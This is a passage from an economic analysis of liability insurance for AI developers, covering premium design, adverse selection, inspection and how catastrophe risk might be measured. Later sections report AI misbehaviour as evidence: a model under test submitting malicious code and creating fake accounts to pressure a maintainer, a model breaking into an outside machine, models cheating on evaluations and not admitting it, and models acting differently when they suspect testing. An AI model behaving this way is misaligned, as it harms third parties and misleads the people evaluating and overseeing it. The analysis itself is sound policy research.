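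The results change again when care reduces the size of a disaster rather than its probability. For an AI developer, this care might include a quick way to shut down a model that has escaped the developer's control, or a plan for warning companies the model could attack. Kim and Koh adapted Shavell's model to this kind of care in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* and found that the best policy could be to ban judgment-proof people from the activity.

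Suppose a different $40 million package in the example leaves the chance of a loss at 2% but halves its size to $5 billion. Society again gains $100 million. The uninsured $1 billion developer gains nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it. A $2 billion policy with exact rating doesn't help, because the insurer would pay the full $2 billion in both cases. This package becomes worthwhile to the developer only if the limit exceeds $6 billion, compared with $3 billion for the package that reduces the probability. Low limits therefore give developers especially little incentive to contain accidents once they start.

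### Rewarding care and restraining activity

So far we have considered only how carefully the developer works. The developer must also decide whether to do the work at all, and even a crude charge can improve that decision.

Suppose the $1 billion developer could take on a project that earns $150 million before any payments for safety, insurance or damages, and that these earnings equal the project's value to society. The project has the same 2% chance of a $10 billion loss, or 1% with the original package. With no insurance, the developer goes ahead without the package because it expects to lose only $20 million. Society gets $150 million of value but $200 million of expected harm, an expected net loss of $50 million.

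A size-scaled premium could charge $200 million for any project this large. The developer would then abandon the project, and society would avoid the loss. With exact rating, the developer would adopt the package, pay $140 million for safety and insurance, and go ahead, and society would gain $10 million. The size-scaled premium is therefore better than leaving the developer uninsured, but it stops a project that would have been worth doing carefully.

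For a project worth $250 million, the size-scaled premium doesn't change the developer's safety effort. The developer pays the $200 million premium and goes ahead without the package, as it would have done uninsured, because spending another $40 million on the package wouldn't lower the premium.

A government could fill this gap with a safety rule. Shavell points out that direct regulation can enforce care but does not make a firm pay for the harm that remains, so the firm may still do too much of the risky work. A size-scaled charge can make the firm pay for that harm but does not enforce care. If the law required the package and the insurer charged $100 million for a project of this size, the developer would face the same $140 million as with exact rating. An inspector would still have to check that the package was in use, but nobody would have to estimate how the premium should respond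 to each change in care.

Trout argues that insurers of AI developers could manage at least this crude kind of pricing, using easily verified facts such as the scale of a company's operations and the sectors where customers use its models. Trout also thinks competition leads developers to deploy models faster and more widely than is best for society. If so, restraining activity is valuable even when the insurer cannot reward care.

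The charge must track the activity that causes the danger, though, and revenue often does not. A charge on computing power tracks that activity better, but a developer could avoid part of it by building an equally dangerous model with less computing.

The charge must also be large enough to affect a developer's decisions. If New York split its costs by revenue among the four developers in the earlier example, an extra $1 billion of revenue would add at most about $31,000 to a developer's bill.

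### Why rich developers may still take too little care

In the basic model, a developer that can pay for its disasters already takes the right amount of care, so insurance cannot improve its care. Trout argues in a 2025 article that real AI developers take much less care than this, for reasons largely unrelated to being judgment-proof. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI and could benefit from stronger demand for it, but states in the article that the company did not fund the research.

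Trout starts with the efficient level of care and considers what pushes a firm below it. Insurance reduces care further through moral hazard, while the insurer's efforts to prevent losses raise it again. If those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, insurance has what Trout calls a "net regulatory effect". This can happen only if the firm was taking too little care to begin with, so Trout looks for pressures that would lead AI developers to do so.

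Overconfidence is one of them. Suppose the rich developer believes that the package would cut the chance of disaster from 0.6% to 0.3%, when the true figures are 2% and 1%. It thinks it would gain $30 million, and declines. Trout suggests that such overconfidence is common among founders of technology start-ups, and that the company most willing to build a powerful system quickly is likely to be the one that most underestimates its risks. An insurer with a more accurate estimate can correct the mistake by basing its premium on that estimate.

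A developer may also expect the government to rescue it. If it thinks taxpayers would cover 70% of the loss, it has only $3 billion at stake and again gains $30 million from the package. Trout considers such a rescue increasingly plausible as governments come to treat the AI industry as critical to the economy and national security. A risk-rated premium on the whole loss would make the developer pay for the part it expected taxpayers to cover.

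Even an exact premium may not increase safety effort when developers are racing each other. Suppose adopting the package would delay the rich developer's new model by a few months and lose it $200 million of profit to rivals. The package would then cost $240 million in total, more than the $100 million it saves on the premium. Trout accepts that accurate prices alone would not solve this problem, since a firm would face much the same trade-off with or without insurance. But an insurer could refuse to cover any developer that lacked certain safeguards. If all the leading developers had to meet the same condition, none would lose sales to a less careful rival.

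Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities, or ran them only after release, as evidence that the race reduces care. OpenAI also disbanded a team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence makes underinvestment in safety plausible, but it does not show how much care would be efficient or how far developers fall short of that level.

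Safety research creates a related problem because competitors can copy the results. A project might cost $150 million and reduce the harm expected from each of three developers by $100 million. No single developer would pay for it, even if premiums matched risk exactly, because its premium would fall by only $100 million. An insurer that covered all three would expect to save $300 million in claims, and could fund the research if it kept enough of that saving. Trout therefore favours compulsory cover from a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together.

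Developers also share a reputation, so a disaster at one could drive customers away from the others and bring stricter laws for everyone. Each has some reason to let its competitors pay to protect that reputation. Good intentions would not fully solve this, because one developer's mistake could be enough to cause a disaster. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system was safe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%.

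Expected future profits can give a firm more reason to take care. The basic model counts only the assets a firm owns today, but its owners would also lose its future profits if a disaster closed it. A developer with $1 billion of assets and another $5 billion in expected profits has $6 billion at stake, enough to make the package worthwhile. Trout describes research by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who found that this motive can even lead a firm to take too much care if liability is the main threat to its survival, but that the firm takes less care than the basic model predicts if poor profits are the main threat. Trout suspects that AI start-ups are in the second group, since many lose money and fear falling behind more than they fear a rare disaster.

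### When the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard

An insurer spends money on prevention only if it thinks the spending is worthwhile. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. Large companies are also cheaper to inspect, per dollar of cover, than thousands of small customers. For frequent small losses, an insurer can start with a rough price and correct it as claims arrive. It cannot safely wait for data when a single claim might ruin it, so it has more reason to study the risk beforehand or refuse the business.

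Competition can weaken insurers' efforts to make developers safer. If one insurer spends heavily on improving a developer's safety, a rival can offer that developer a lower price and benefit from the reduced risk. A monopoly insurer avoids this problem, as does a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout finds that mutuals feature in nearly all the prominent cases where insurers have acted as effective regulators.

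The insurer may also find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent harm. Suppose the rich developer has full cover, and $5 million of legal work would halve its victims' chance of winning in court. The legal work would reduce expected claims from $200 million to $100 million, as the $40 million package would, but it would not prevent any harm. An insurer that priced claims perfectly would reward both equally. Trout regards this as the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail. Clear and strict liability would reduce the problem, because a developer could not avoid paying by arguing that it had been careful enough.

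The evidence on pollution, as Trout summarises it, fits the framework fairly well. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution seems to have reduced harm slightly at best, and sometimes to have increased it. For rare, serious accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, insurance seems to have made firms safer. But inspectors can examine a tank, and enough tanks have leaked to show which kinds are dangerous, while there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

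## Who joins, who leaves and what a menu of prices reveals

An insurer can influence only the developers it covers, so it matters which ones buy. Suppose three developers each face a possible claim of $2 billion. The yearly chance of a claim is 0.5% for the safest, 1% for the middle one and 2% for the riskiest, so their expected yearly claims are $10 million, $20 million and $40 million. Each knows its own risk and could pay the claim itself, but prefers a steady premium to a rare, enormous bill, so it would pay up to 1.3 times its expected claims for full cover. The insurer knows the three figures but can't tell which developer is which.

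Ignoring its expenses, the insurer breaks even at a common price of $23.3 million. The safest developer would pay at most $13 million, so it leaves. The other two have average expected claims of $30 million, so the price rises to $30 million. The middle developer would pay at most $26 million, so it leaves too. Only the riskiest remains, at a price of $40 million. The other two end up without cover, even though they wanted it and an insurer could have sold it to them at a profit.

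Adverse selection doesn't always go this far. If the developers' yearly chances were 0.9%, 1% and 1.1%, the common price would be $20 million, and even the safest developer would pay up to $23.4 million, so it would stay. The result also depends on the developers having enough to lose. If the riskiest developer in the earlier example had only $500 million in assets, it would expect to lose $10 million a year without insurance and would pay at most $13 million for cover. It would leave along with the safest, and the insurer would keep only the middle developer.

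A mandate to buy full cover stops the departures. Each developer then pays $23.3 million, which is $13.3 million too much for the safest and $3.3 million too much for the middle one. Together, these two subsidise the riskiest by $16.7 million a year. The subsidy could affect safety even if no developer changes how carefully it works, because a dangerous project that would lose money at a $40 million premium may be profitable at $23.3 million.

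### Sorting developers with a menu

An insurer can try to avoid both the departures and the subsidy by selling different amounts of cover at different prices. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) analyses how this works when customers know their own risks and insurers don't. In its model, insurers can enter the market freely, and each policy specifies a price and an amount of cover.

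They show that a single policy for everyone can't last. High-risk customers value an extra dollar of cover more, because they are more likely to need it. A rival can therefore offer slightly less cover at a lower price and attract only the low-risk customers. The original insurer is left with the high-risk ones, at a price set for a mix of both, and loses money.

A menu may last if it offers high-risk customers full cover and low-risk customers partial cover, each at a price that matches their risk. The insurer limits the low-risk customers' cover just enough that high-risk customers don't want it. The table applies this to the three developers, assuming that each values every dollar of cover at 1.3 times its expected cost.

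| Developer | Policy limit | Yearly premium | Benefit lost compared with full cover at a fair price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | $2 billion | $40 million | None |
| Middle | $750 million | $7.5 million | $3.75 million |
| Safest | $281 million | $1.4 million | $2.6 million |

The riskiest developer values full cover at $52 million and pays $40 million, so it gains $12 million. It would value the $750 million policy at $19.5 million and pay $7.5 million, for the same gain. It therefore has no reason to switch, but it would switch if the limit were any higher, and the insurer would lose money. Likewise, the safest developer's limit has to be low enough that the middle developer doesn't switch to that policy. Because the claim is always $2 billion, the insurer could get the same result with deductibles, with the middle developer paying the first $1.25 billion.

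Under this sorting, the safer developers go without cover they want. The riskiest developer gains nothing from this, since it would pay $40 million for full cover anyway. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if high-risk customers disclosed their risk, the others could have full cover and nobody would be worse off.

Low limits may also hurt victims. The safest developer's policy would pay $281 million towards a $2 billion loss, and victims would depend on the developer for the rest. A government can prevent this by requiring full cover, but then the insurer can no longer use limits to tell developers apart.

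Sometimes no menu is stable. Suppose there are two developers, with yearly chances of a loss of 1% and 1.1%. The best menu limits the safer one to about $1.53 billion of cover. Both would prefer a common policy with full cover at $21 million, because the safer developer would pay only a small subsidy to the riskier one. But a rival could then offer $1.9 billion of cover for $19.6 million. The safer developer would gain slightly by switching and the riskier one would lose slightly, so the rival would attract only the safer one and make a profit. The common policy would then lose money. Once its insurer withdrew it, the riskier developer would also move to the rival's policy, and the rival would lose money too, collecting $39.2 million against expected claims of $39.9 million.

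In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, no menu is stable when customers' risks are similar, when there are few high-risk customers, or when low-risk customers badly want full cover. If risk varies continuously across customers, the model never has a stable menu.

Later economists found equilibria by changing the model's assumptions. Farinha Luz (2014), in *Characterization and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance*, assumes a limited number of insurers and finds that they vary their offers at random in the cases where Rothschild and Stiglitz found no equilibrium. In those cases, some customers subsidize others. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko (2018), in *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information*, let insurers and customers choose what information to disclose and find that an equilibrium always exists.

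### A handful of large buyers

Leading AI developers are few and very large, so an insurer can send engineers to inspect each one instead of publishing a menu of prices and waiting to see who chooses what. A $1 million inspection is worthwhile if it prevents a $30 million mistake in the premium.

But insurance is harder with so few customers. Rothschild and Stiglitz assume that insurers can spread their risks, and they exclude dangers such as nuclear war, floods and plagues. An insurer that covered the three developers in full at fair prices would collect $70 million a year and face about a 3.5% annual chance of at least one $2 billion claim. One such claim would use up more than 28 years of premiums. The insurer would need a large capital reserve and would have to charge extra for it. If that extra charge exceeded 30% of expected claims, none of the three would buy.

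The insurer would also learn little from claims about whether its menu worked, since the three developers have about a 70% chance of going ten years without a claim.

Menus also fail if customers can secretly combine policies. The riskiest developer could buy the $750 million policy from each of three insurers and get $2.25 billion of cover for $22.5 million, a little over half the fair price for that much cover. Rothschild and Stiglitz suggest that insurers can prevent this by paying only for losses that no other policy covers. Such terms should be fairly easy to enforce on a few well-known companies.

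With few insurers, a common price may last longer than the basic model predicts. The rival in the two-developer example assumes that the common policy will stay on sale. In a model by Charles Wilson, insurers foresee that competitors will withdraw policies that lose money. The rival would then expect the common policy to be withdrawn, leaving it with both developers, so it wouldn't make its offer. Rothschild and Stiglitz think this assumption fits a market with one or a few insurers better than a competitive one, and insurance for AI catastrophes is likely to have few insurers.

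### When the riskiest developers buy the least

So far we have assumed that the riskiest developer wants insurance most, but buyers differ in more than risk. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) criticise the Rothschild and Stiglitz model for ignoring this. A cautious company might work carefully and also buy a lot of insurance, while an overconfident one might do neither.

Suppose the riskiest developer wrongly believes that its yearly chance of a claim is 0.4%, so it would pay at most $10.4 million for full cover. If the safest developer is nervous enough to pay $16 million, or 1.6 times its expected claims, an insurer can cover the safest and middle developers for $15 million each, less than the $23.3 million in the original example. Both of them then have cover, but the riskiest developer has none.

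Car insurance shows signs of this pattern. In one US state that Jin and Vasserman studied, drivers with $500,000 of liability cover had average liability claims of about $108, compared with $155 for drivers with $40,000. These are raw averages, and people who buy more cover may differ in age, income or where they live. But if drivers bought more cover mainly because they expected more accidents, we would expect those with more cover to have higher average claims.

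A menu can badly mislead an insurer about the overconfident developer. That developer would choose the $281 million policy in the table, because it thinks it is even safer than the developer the policy is meant for. The insurer would collect $1.4 million and expect to pay $5.6 million a year. If overconfidence is as common among AI founders as Trout suspects, a small policy could mean either that a developer is safe or that it fails to see the danger. Overconfidence is also a reason for compulsory cover, separate from rising prices, because the company that most needs an outsider's opinion of its risk may be the least likely to buy one.

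### Inspection in return for a discount

An insurer that cannot trust what a developer's choice of policy reveals could ask to inspect the company. The best evidence on how voluntary inspection works comes from Jin and Vasserman's research on car insurance. They followed more than a million drivers in 22 US states from 2012 to 2016, when an insurer introduced a tracking programme. New customers could plug in a device that recorded distance, night driving, high speeds and hard braking for up to six months.

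Drivers got a discount for signing up, averaging 4.6% in part of the data, and then a discount or surcharge at renewal based on their results. The average monitored driver's renewal price was about 7% lower than it would otherwise have been. Only about 10% to 20% of new customers finished the programme.

Monitored drivers make fewer claims both because monitoring leads them to drive more safely and because safer drivers tend to volunteer. Jin and Vasserman separated these effects by comparing the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, using unmonitored drivers to allow for other changes over time. They found that drivers became about 30% safer while they were monitored. This improvement accounted for 64% of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers in the first six months, and the rest came from safer drivers choosing to take part.

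The better driving didn't last after monitoring ended, which suggests that a single inspection might improve an AI developer's work only for a while. But the information remained useful, as drivers who had finished the programme were still 22% safer over the next six months than those who had not. Monitored drivers with scores in the top fifth were about 60% safer than unmonitored drivers, and those in the bottom fifth were 40% more dangerous.

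In *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (NBER, 2021), Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme produced a net gain of about $13 per driver per year, and that larger discounts for signing up and smaller ones for good results could have raised this to about $21. The insurer kept its data from competitors, so it could charge safe drivers less than its rivals did and still make extra profit. They predict that if the insurer had to share the data, it would monitor fewer people and customers would be worse off overall.

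This objection to sharing would be weaker if an AI developer paid for its own inspection and showed the results to several insurers, but the developer could then withhold a bad report. Drivers could similarly quit monitoring during a two-month grace period, when the insurer told them what discount to expect. About 27% of those who started monitoring dropped out, nearly all in that period. They were about as risky as drivers who had never joined, so most were probably not hiding very risky driving. A developer with billions of dollars at stake might be more likely to hide bad results, which insurers could prevent by requiring the inspector to report to them directly.

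### When staying silent gives a developer away

If the safest developers accept inspection, the others may have to follow, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose cover is compulsory, all three developers pay the common price of $23.3 million, and a reliable inspection costs nothing. The safest developer accepts inspection and pays $10 million. Insurers now know that the other two have average expected claims of $30 million, and charge each of them that amount. The middle developer therefore accepts inspection and pays $20 million. Insurers can then charge the riskiest developer $40 million without inspecting it, because it is the only one left.

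The process stalls if inspection is costly. The inspector's fee may be the smallest part of the cost, because developers may also fear that trade secrets will leak or that lawyers will use the findings against them. If inspection costs each developer $12 million, the safest still accepts it, because it saves $13.3 million. The middle developer would save only $10 million, so it stays in the common pool with the riskiest. If inspection costs $15 million, no developer accepts it.

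Inspection is much less attractive when cover is voluntary. The safest developer gains only $3 million from full cover at a fair price, so it would go uninsured rather than accept an inspection costing more than that. If cover were mandatory, it would accept an inspection costing up to $13.3 million, because that would be its only way to avoid subsidising riskier developers.

Unravelling stalled in car insurance. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would give up $93 to avoid being monitored. The insurer they studied could not easily push drivers into monitoring by charging unmonitored drivers more, because those drivers could go to a competitor. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, also found that monitored drivers improve and that privacy worries limit how many sign up.

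Refusing also cost drivers little because so few others took part. If 15% of drivers are 22% safer than the rest, their leaving the pool raises the average claims of those who remain by only about 3%. When the safest of the three developers leaves the pool, the average rises by 29%. With so few developers, a single inspection could therefore put heavy pressure on the others.

But insurers can draw conclusions about a developer's risk from its refusal to be inspected only if inspectors can reliably tell the safest developer from the riskiest. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that insurers can't currently see how companies govern their AI systems or whether their claimed safeguards exist.

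### What deposit insurers cannot do with prices

Deposit insurers have a similar problem, since a bank knows more about its own loans than they do. In *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?*, Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992) considered an insurer that sets premiums according to the capital each bank reports. They proved that, unless the government subsidises deposits, such an insurer in a competitive, deregulated market generally cannot charge every bank its expected cost without giving some banks a reason to misrepresent their risk. The same is true if the insurer sorts banks by something other than capital.

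A simplified version shows why. Suppose two banks each have $1 billion of insured deposits. One has a 1% chance of failing and the other 2%, and the insurer would recover nothing after a failure, so their fair premiums are $10 million and $20 million. Suppose also that competition has removed any other profit from deposits, so a bank that pays its fair premium gains nothing from insurance. The riskier bank could then gain $10 million by choosing the terms meant for the safer one. The insurer could make those terms less attractive by covering fewer deposits, but the riskier bank would still gain from choosing them unless they covered no deposits at all.

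Let q be a bank's chance of failure, D(q) the deposits it insures and P(D) the premium. Fair pricing means P(D(q)) = qD(q). The bank chooses D to maximise qD − P(D), so P′(D) = q. Differentiating the fair-pricing condition with respect to q gives P′(D)D′(q) = D(q) + qD′(q). Since P′(D) = q, this reduces to D(q) = 0. Fair pricing is therefore compatible with the bank's optimal choice only if the insurer covers no deposits.

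The menu for AI developers avoids this problem because each developer values cover at more than its expected cost. The riskiest developer gains $12 million from its own policy and would lose that by switching. If developers valued cover at exactly its expected cost, the riskiest would gain nothing from its own policy and would take any cheaper one, so the other developers' limits would have to shrink to zero. Chan and colleagues allow an exception when the insurer is the least risk-averse party in the economy, presumably because banks then benefit from passing their risk to it.

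Freixas and Rochet (1995), in *Fair pricing of deposit insurance*, replied that fair pricing becomes possible once banks have a real economic reason to manage deposits. Craine (1995), in *Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance and Bank Charter Policy*, likewise found that a market with fair premiums can work if people value insured accounts enough for banks to profit from them. By the same reasoning, AI developers with valuable businesses to protect should be easier to sort than those that barely break even.

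Freixas and Rochet also concluded that fair pricing is never desirable when banks have hidden information. A small subsidy to riskier banks can make everyone better off, because the insurer can then impose milder limits on the safe ones. In the example with chances of 1% and 1.1%, the common policy costs the safer developer $1 million more than its expected claims, but the developer still prefers it to the limited cover on the menu. Too much subsidy creates unfair competition, so the best premiums in their model balance that harm against the harm from hidden information.

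They were studying who should pay and how much cover banks should have. For AI, a government may care more about preventing catastrophes. In the three-developer example, the developer most likely to cause a catastrophe receives a subsidy of $16.7 million a year. That seems much harder to justify than a $1 million subsidy between two developers with nearly the same risk.

Regulators can combine prices with other tools. *Optimal regulation of a fully insured deposit banking system* recommends different capital requirements for different banks, with lower premiums for those that hold more capital, and finds that licensing banks reduces the cost of hidden information. *State-Contingent Regulatory Mechanisms and Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance* (Nagarajan and Sealey, 1998) proposes setting each bank's charge afterwards, based on its performance relative to the market. This would be difficult for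 AI catastrophes because a careless developer would usually look as good as its competitors until the disaster, and might be bankrupt after it.

Craine would sort banks by what they are allowed to do, which avoids having to estimate hidden risks. Banks that held only publicly traded assets could offer insured accounts, and lenders whose assets outsiders can't value would have to raise money privately. A government could similarly guarantee only AI work that outsiders can inspect. But bystanders to an AI accident, unlike people who fund those lenders privately, haven't agreed to take a risk. Refusing to guarantee work that outsiders can't inspect would leave bystanders unprotected unless the government also restricted that work.

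### Ways out of a compulsory scheme

A mandate doesn't keep everyone in the common pool if developers can use captives, which are insurers they own. The safest developer could buy its $2 billion policy from its captive. Its expected claims would still cost its corporate group $10 million a year, but it would no longer pay the extra $13.3 million. The common price would then rise to $30 million, and the middle developer would have reason to leave too. Only the riskiest would remain, paying $40 million, as in the voluntary market.

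A captive may also have too little money to pay claims. If an accident causes $2 billion in losses and bankrupts the parent, a captive holding $100 million can cover little of what victims are owed. The government could require the captive to hold enough assets or to buy cover from an outside insurer, which would have its own reason to examine the developer. Trout's stricter proposal for compulsory cover would bar pure captives, which insure only their owners.

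Developers can also avoid the charge by relocating, and how the government sets the charge affects which of them have the most reason to go. Under a common price, it is the safest developer, which overpays by $13.3 million. Under exact rating, nobody overpays, but the riskiest developer would save the most by leaving because its bill is $40 million. Its departure would help the insurer but perhaps nobody else, since a model built abroad can still do harm at home. A government can make leaving less attractive by charging every developer that serves customers in its territory, wherever it trains its models, though this would miss developers with no customers there.

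Some developers might stay out of the scheme by keeping their revenue below a threshold or letting a smaller company operate the model. Others could remain in the scheme but shift liability to their customers. CSIS notes that AI suppliers already cap what they owe business customers, which leaves those customers with the remaining risk. If a premium depends on the claims a developer expects to pay, such a cap could lower the premium without making the model safer.

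## Whether a developer's risk can be measured well enough to price

In the earlier example, the three developers had a 0.5%, 1% and 2% chance of a $2 billion claim each year. To charge them $10 million, $20 million and $40 million, an insurer has to tell those chances apart. To reward care, it also has to notice when a developer becomes safer. Car insurers can do both fairly well because their customers crash often enough to provide evidence. No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe, so an insurer would have to rely mostly on other evidence.

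### What an insurer can learn from past losses

Losses are the most trustworthy evidence of risk, because a developer would struggle to hide a $2 billion loss, but there are too few of them. If each of five developers had a 1% chance of such a loss each year, an insurer would need 200 years, on average, to observe ten. Even then, luck could easily make its estimate of the risk a third too high or too low.

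A decade without an incident barely helps an insurer distinguish a developer with a 0.5% yearly chance of one from a developer with a 1% chance. The first has about a 95% probability of a clean decade, and the second about 90%. If the insurer starts out thinking that a developer is equally likely to be either type, ten clean years raise the probability that it is the safer one from 50% to just 51%.

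Actuaries have a standard formula for how far to trust a customer's own record. The insurer multiplies the customer's past loss rate by a weight, Z, multiplies the average rate for all its customers by 1 − Z, and adds the two. The weight is

Z = n/(n + k)

where n is the number of years in the record. To find k, the insurer divides the random variation in one customer's yearly losses by the variation in true risk between customers. If luck matters a lot, or if customers are much alike, k is large and the record gets little weight.

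The three developers' average yearly chance of a claim is about 0.0117. With claims this rare, the random variance is roughly equal to that average. The variance between the developers' true chances is 0.0000389, so k, the ratio of the first variance to the second, is about 300 years. After ten years, Z, the weight given to a developer's own record, is 10/310, or about 3%. Ten years without a claim would lower a developer's premium from the common price of $23.3 million to $22.6 million, while a single claim in that time would raise it from the common price to $29 million.

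Z is also the average rating sensitivity of a charge that depends only on past losses. If the riskiest developer halved its yearly chance of a loss to 1%, its expected harm would fall by $20 million a year. After a decade at the new level, its premium would be, on average, about $650,000 lower than if it had done nothing, which is about 3% of the reduction in expected harm. The $1 billion developer in the earlier example needed a sensitivity above 40% before its safety package was worth buying.

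A ten-year record would also describe technology the developer had long since replaced. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose how to insure AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight. They note that the length of the tasks agents can finish alone is doubling about every four months. At that pace it grows about 500-fold in three years, so they expect models built on past claims always to lag behind the real risk.

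### Near misses, and why developers might hide them

An insurer could learn faster from near misses, events that might have led to a disaster but didn't. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm followed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

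The table shows how much weight a developer's own record would deserve if near misses were 20 or 100 times as common as disasters and this ratio were the same for every developer.

| Events in the record | Average per developer each year | k, in years | Z after 3 years | Z after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters only | 0.012 | 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 20 near misses per disaster | 0.23 | 15 | 17% | 40% |
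| 100 near misses per disaster | 1.2 | 3 | 50% | 77% |

If there were 100 near misses per disaster, a developer's three-year record would carry as much weight as the industry average. But nobody can check the ratio until disasters have happened, and it may well differ between developers. One might have frequent small failures but an excellent final safeguard, while another might have no failures before its first disaster.

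It can also be hard to decide who was responsible for a near miss. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases. Anthropic could reasonably object to a higher premium for an incident in AISI's test, under conditions its customers never meet. The insurer could reply that a better-trained model would have stayed within the exercise even under those conditions.

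The number of incidents on record also depends on how thoroughly developers search for them. Anthropic recently disclosed that in January 2026 an early version of its Opus 4.6 model had broken into an outside organisation's machine during a test and viewed one person's information. It was the fourth such attack the company had disclosed, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. A company that never searched its records would have had less to disclose. If there were 100 near misses per disaster, the riskiest of the three developers would have two a year and the safest would have one every two years. If the riskiest recorded only a quarter of its near misses, the two would have the same recorded rate.

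A charge for each reported incident makes this worse. In the same example, one more near miss in a three-year record would add about $3.3 million to a developer's yearly premium. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers. A developer that thought it could keep an incident secret might therefore save more in a year than the largest fine it risked. Employers have a similar reason to suppress injury claims when those claims raise their premiums. The charge would also give the developer less reason to look for incidents, which a reporting deadline can't easily fix.

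Trout and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. They also want a voluntary, anonymised database of other incidents at NIST, the US standards agency, modelled on NASA's reporting system for aviation safety. Anonymity would make reporting safer for developers, and insurers could learn a lot about the industry from the reports, but an insurer can't use an anonymous report to rate the developer that sent it.

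*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that courts should award punitive damages in near-miss cases, large enough to make the developer bear the risk of the catastrophe it nearly caused. This would give developers a strong reason to prevent near misses, but also to hide them. The approach seems most workable when the near miss harmed someone, because the victim could then sue even if the developer reported nothing.

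### Size, computing power and use

Revenue and computing power are much easier to measure than risk. Accountants already audit revenue, and an inspector can check a developer's account of its training runs against electricity bills, chip purchases and cloud invoices. But neither measures how careful a developer is. A developer could also reduce its reported computing power by splitting a project into runs that it counts separately, or by training a small model to copy a large one.

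Trout and colleagues call revenue a crude proxy even for activity. A firm that occasionally uses an AI system to summarise documents has much less exposure than one that runs many AI customer-service agents, though both may earn the same. They would prefer to measure use directly, for example by counting requests to the model, and to get the figures automatically from the model's provider.

That works when the policyholder is the provider's customer. If the policyholder is OpenAI or Anthropic, the provider would be reporting on itself. Counting customer requests would also miss much of the danger, because developers run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them. An insurer could also ask for internal usage figures, but it would need an inspector to verify them.

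### Tests of what models can do and tend to do

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can do harmful things, such as break into a network. Outside experts can run them if the developer gives them access. The results help an insurer estimate how bad an accident might be, but they provide little information about how likely one is. Two developers with equally capable models would get the same score even if only one kept its model secure.

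A model that cheats on tests can score too high and look more capable than it is, and its developer would then pay too much. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated. Some looked up answers online or probed the testing software.

Scores can also be too low, for instance if testers give a model poor tools or too little time. A developer that pays by score has a strong incentive to tell the insurer about errors that raise its charge but none to mention errors that lower it, so the latter would tend to go uncorrected.

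AISI found that stronger models were no more likely to cheat, and it attributes cheating more to how a developer trains a model than to the model's abilities. The cheating rate might therefore be a better measure of a developer's care than the test score. But the rate is hard to measure. Models admitted their wrongdoing less than half the time when asked, and AISI treats the rates it detected as lower bounds.

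Other tests examine what a model tends to do, for example whether it bypasses restrictions. These are less reliable if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI (2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developer intends.

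A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the suspicion mattered. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found such cases in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

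OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about being tested. The models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use.

This is fairly good news for insurers, who could use the scores to sort models into bands even if every score was wrong. They would still have to guess whether the premiums for two bands should differ by $1 million or $30 million. No premium depended on the results when OpenAI ran its study. Once millions of dollars depend on a score, developers may train their models on similar tests, which could make the ranking less reliable. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious failures may be too rare to see in routine use, or may occur only under conditions that its tests do not cover.

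Models may also be getting harder to check. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Rating safeguards: the proposal for AI agents

Trout and colleagues propose the most detailed method so far for turning such evidence into a price. Their formula is a sketch, but it shows what an insurer would need to know:

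Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident. Insurers would estimate it from past incidents and from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail as badly as possible. Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use. Until insurers have enough claims data, they would estimate it by running the agent on realistic tasks and counting its failures. Exposure is the amount of use.

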